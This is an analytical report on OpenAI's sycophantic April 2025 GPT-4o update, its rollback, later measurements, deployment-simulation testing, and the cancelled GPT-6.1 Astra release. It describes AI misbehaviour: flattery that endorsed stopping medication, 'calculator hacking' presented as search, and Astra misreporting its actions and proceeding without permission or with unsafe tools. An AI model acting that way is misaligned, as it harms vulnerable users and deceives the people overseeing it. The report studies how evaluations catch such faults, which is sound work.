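Before release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts without live users, and the results generally looked good. It also ran A/B tests, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing their reactions with those of users on the old one. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the responses of this version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

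OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to each new model, which it called a "vibe check." Some of them said HH felt slightly off. The company had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, although its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave, prohibited sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI weighed the favourable numbers against its testers' unease and released the update.

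The accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. According to the investigation, the team objected that the model validated users excessively and was too inclined to keep them talking. Staff may have discussed the problem without entering it in the formal review. On either account, OpenAI had a warning about this version before release. Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was putting the automated tests and A/B results ahead of the testers' concerns.

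### From release to rollback

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. Users complained almost immediately. By Sunday the company had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that accompany every conversation) to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

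OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour problems, including those involving deception and personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before general release. It also promised to announce even subtle updates. It had expected the April update to be subtle and had not announced it proactively.

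### Which kind of feedback found the fault

This incident supports the feedback reading in one respect, because within days the public exposed a fault that OpenAI's formal checks had missed. Tangermann reports in *What Happens If You Tell ChatGPT You're Quitting Your Job* that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, thought the company did not know the extent of the problem until users complained on Reddit and Twitter.

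But OpenAI already had feedback from users, and it was misleading. Their thumbs-up ratings helped cause the fault, and their behaviour in the A/B test helped get it released. Later experiments suggest why. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports that people who received sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise, and said they were more likely to use the AI again. A company that measures success by how often people return will therefore count some sycophancy as an improvement. An A/B test with ten times as many users would probably have produced the same misleading result, with greater statistical confidence.

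The complaints were useful because people could describe what was wrong in their own words. A group of volunteers could have done the same before release, and OpenAI's testers had already done so.

The failure was also common enough to detect without millions of conversations. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that the old version praised 30 of 100 terrible business ideas and the new one praised 60. A developer could run that comparison in an afternoon, and the difference would be far too large to be chance.

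Published tests for sycophancy also existed. Anthropic had developed one in 2022, and Georgetown Law lists two public collections. The March version of Fanous et al. (2025), which tested GPT-4o itself on mathematics and medical advice, appeared about seven weeks before the update. Testing was therefore feasible, but we can't tell whether these particular tests would have caught the April fault, because a model can hold firm on a medical fact and still overpraise a bad business idea. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) later audited the Fanous et al. test and found that an untested detail of its prompt templates could determine which model looked more sycophantic.

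Adler raised the same doubt in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025). He had led OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities and thought the company should definitely have tested for sycophancy, but he asked what such tests would have shown. OpenAI might have run a poor test, passed it and released the model with more confidence. Even so, OpenAI had a written rule, public tests to start from and uneasy staff, so this is a stronger case of under-testing than Bing Chat, where the clearest early complaint may have been about an older model.

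OpenAI said one of its biggest lessons was how many people now used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. It did learn this from public use, but mostly before April. In autumn 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had studied emotional attachment to ChatGPT through a survey of more than 4,000 users and a month-long trial with 981 people. In March 2025, Sam Altman and other leaders received a wave of strange emails from people who felt that the chatbot understood them as nobody else did. Some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen," according to Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on policy research at OpenAI and tested its models on questions about suicide and eating disorders in 2020.

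### Whether the fix lasted

The rollback removed HH but did not end the sycophancy. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG. Altman's remark that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering suggests that GG was sycophantic too. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because an older version would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

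Adler tested ChatGPT after the rollback and concluded that the problem was "far from fixed" and that OpenAI might have over-corrected. Tangermann also got mixed results. ChatGPT responded enthusiastically to a plan to peel other people's oranges for money, but warned that a scheme for posting piggy-bank coins to a central office could cost more in postage than the coins were worth.

Efforts to reduce sycophancy can over-correct, and a developer that measures only flattery would miss this. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra, with and without an instruction to put accuracy first. The instruction made every model less sycophantic, but it also made them more likely to withhold agreement when users deserved it. For GPT-6 Astra, this second kind of failure rose from 0.9% to 15.5% of the relevant scenarios.

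The larger change came with GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. OpenAI reported that sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users in early A/B tests, the kind of trial that had missed the problem in April. *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes a later notice in which OpenAI said that it was making GPT-5 warmer and that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. The developer who started the thread complained that "Great question!" now appeared where it had not before.

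Outside measurements support a partial improvement in sycophancy. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that GPT-5 flattered less and disagreed more than GPT-4o in the chat interface, but still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested models from across the industry and found that all were sycophantic, with no significant trend since 2024.

OpenAI had fixed the weights in one update, but it still had a commercial reason to want a chatbot that people found hard to leave. Mowshowitz's *GPT-5s Are Alive* describes how some users found GPT-5 cold and missed the old model, which OpenAI had withdrawn without warning and then brought back. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. A linked memo included a goal of increasing daily users by 5%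 before the end of the year.

### Harm in four days and over a longer period

The harm from this update is easy to confuse with the harm people attribute to GPT-4o as a whole. During the four or five days the April version was public, users reported that it endorsed stopping medication, and one said it had called them a divine messenger after an hour of conversation. Some of these users were deliberately provoking it. There is no public count of how many people acted on what it told them, and the rollback could not help anyone who already had.

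Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases do not measure the effect of the April update, because GPT-4o had been in use since May 2024 and GG remained the default after the rollback. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in April 2025, had begun discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March, before the update. The cases also do not show how many of the crises would have happened anyway.

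By November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. After Raine's parents sued, OpenAI conceded that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. Neither the lawsuits nor this concession establishes that a chatbot caused a death.

Fixing the wider problem took much longer than the rollback. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an update made with more than 170 mental health experts, which cut unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65–80%. OpenAI released it on 3 October, more than five months after withdrawing HH. A company can replace a model within a day of recognising a fault, but OpenAI was slow to recognise how much of this one remained. By the end of 2025, OpenAI had also begun searching conversations for signs of suicide and self-harm, which it had not been doing that spring.

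### Replaying old conversations with a new model

In June 2026 OpenAI described deployment simulation, a method that might catch such faults earlier. It takes real conversations with an existing model, removes the last reply and has an unreleased model write a new one. Automated graders then count known kinds of misbehaviour in the new replies, and a separate audit looks for unfamiliar ones. The counts give forecast rates of misbehaviour, which OpenAI can check against real use after release.

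*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) evaluated deployment simulation on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. It compared the method with OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. When the rate of some misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92% of the time. The difficult prompts did so 54% of the time, which is barely better than chance.

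The simulation did less well at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4 it forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 of "calculator hacking," in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Overall, the simulation was no more accurate than assuming that every rate would stay the same as in the previous release. Many rates hardly changed, so that assumption was often nearly right. But it can't warn a developer about a sudden change, and the simulation gave the better estimate for eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

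OpenAI has not published a trial of the method on the April 2025 update. The sycophancy was common enough to show up in a modest sample of ordinary conversations, but the graders would have had to look for it. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) includes emotional reliance in its tracked categories but not sycophancy. The audit for unfamiliar faults might have caught it. So far the main evidence for that audit is a simulation OpenAI ran after releasing GPT-5.1, which showed that the audit would have detected one fairly common behaviour, calculator hacking. If either check had found the sycophancy, OpenAI would still have had to trust that result over the A/B tests.

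Deployment simulation gives some support to each reading. It needs conversations from earlier releases, so a company that had never released a model could not run it on its own users' data. Outsiders can run a weaker version on public chats from 2023 and 2024, but those also come from people using released models. But OpenAI had more than two years of ChatGPT conversations by April 2025, and a company with such a record can learn a good deal about how its next model will behave with users without first testing it on them. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, so the company still needs red teams to look for rarer dangers.

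### GPT-6.1 Astra and the promise to block launches

OpenAI's decision to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra after poor alignment results is the best public test so far of its promise to stop a launch over behaviour. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the new model was better than GPT-6 Astra at persisting with tasks. But it did not always tell users honestly what it had done, and it would go ahead without asking permission and sometimes use outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying in scope and avoiding laziness. OpenAI had released the 2025 GPT-4o update after it did well on the measures the company cared about commercially, without measuring the behaviour on which it did badly. With GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI did measure the bad behaviour, and it gave up the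 improvement in persistence by cancelling the release.

In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but said such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem does not necessarily remove the problem. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it peculiar that anyone debated the matter, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

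OpenAI kept its promise with GPT-6.1 Astra, but that decision was easier than the one that had prompted the promise. Astra had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, and deception is hard to defend as a matter of taste. With HH, the evaluations looked good, users came back more often, and the argument for waiting rested on a few people's sense that something was off. In May 2025 OpenAI promised to stop a launch on that kind of evidence too, but the Astra decision did not require it to do so.
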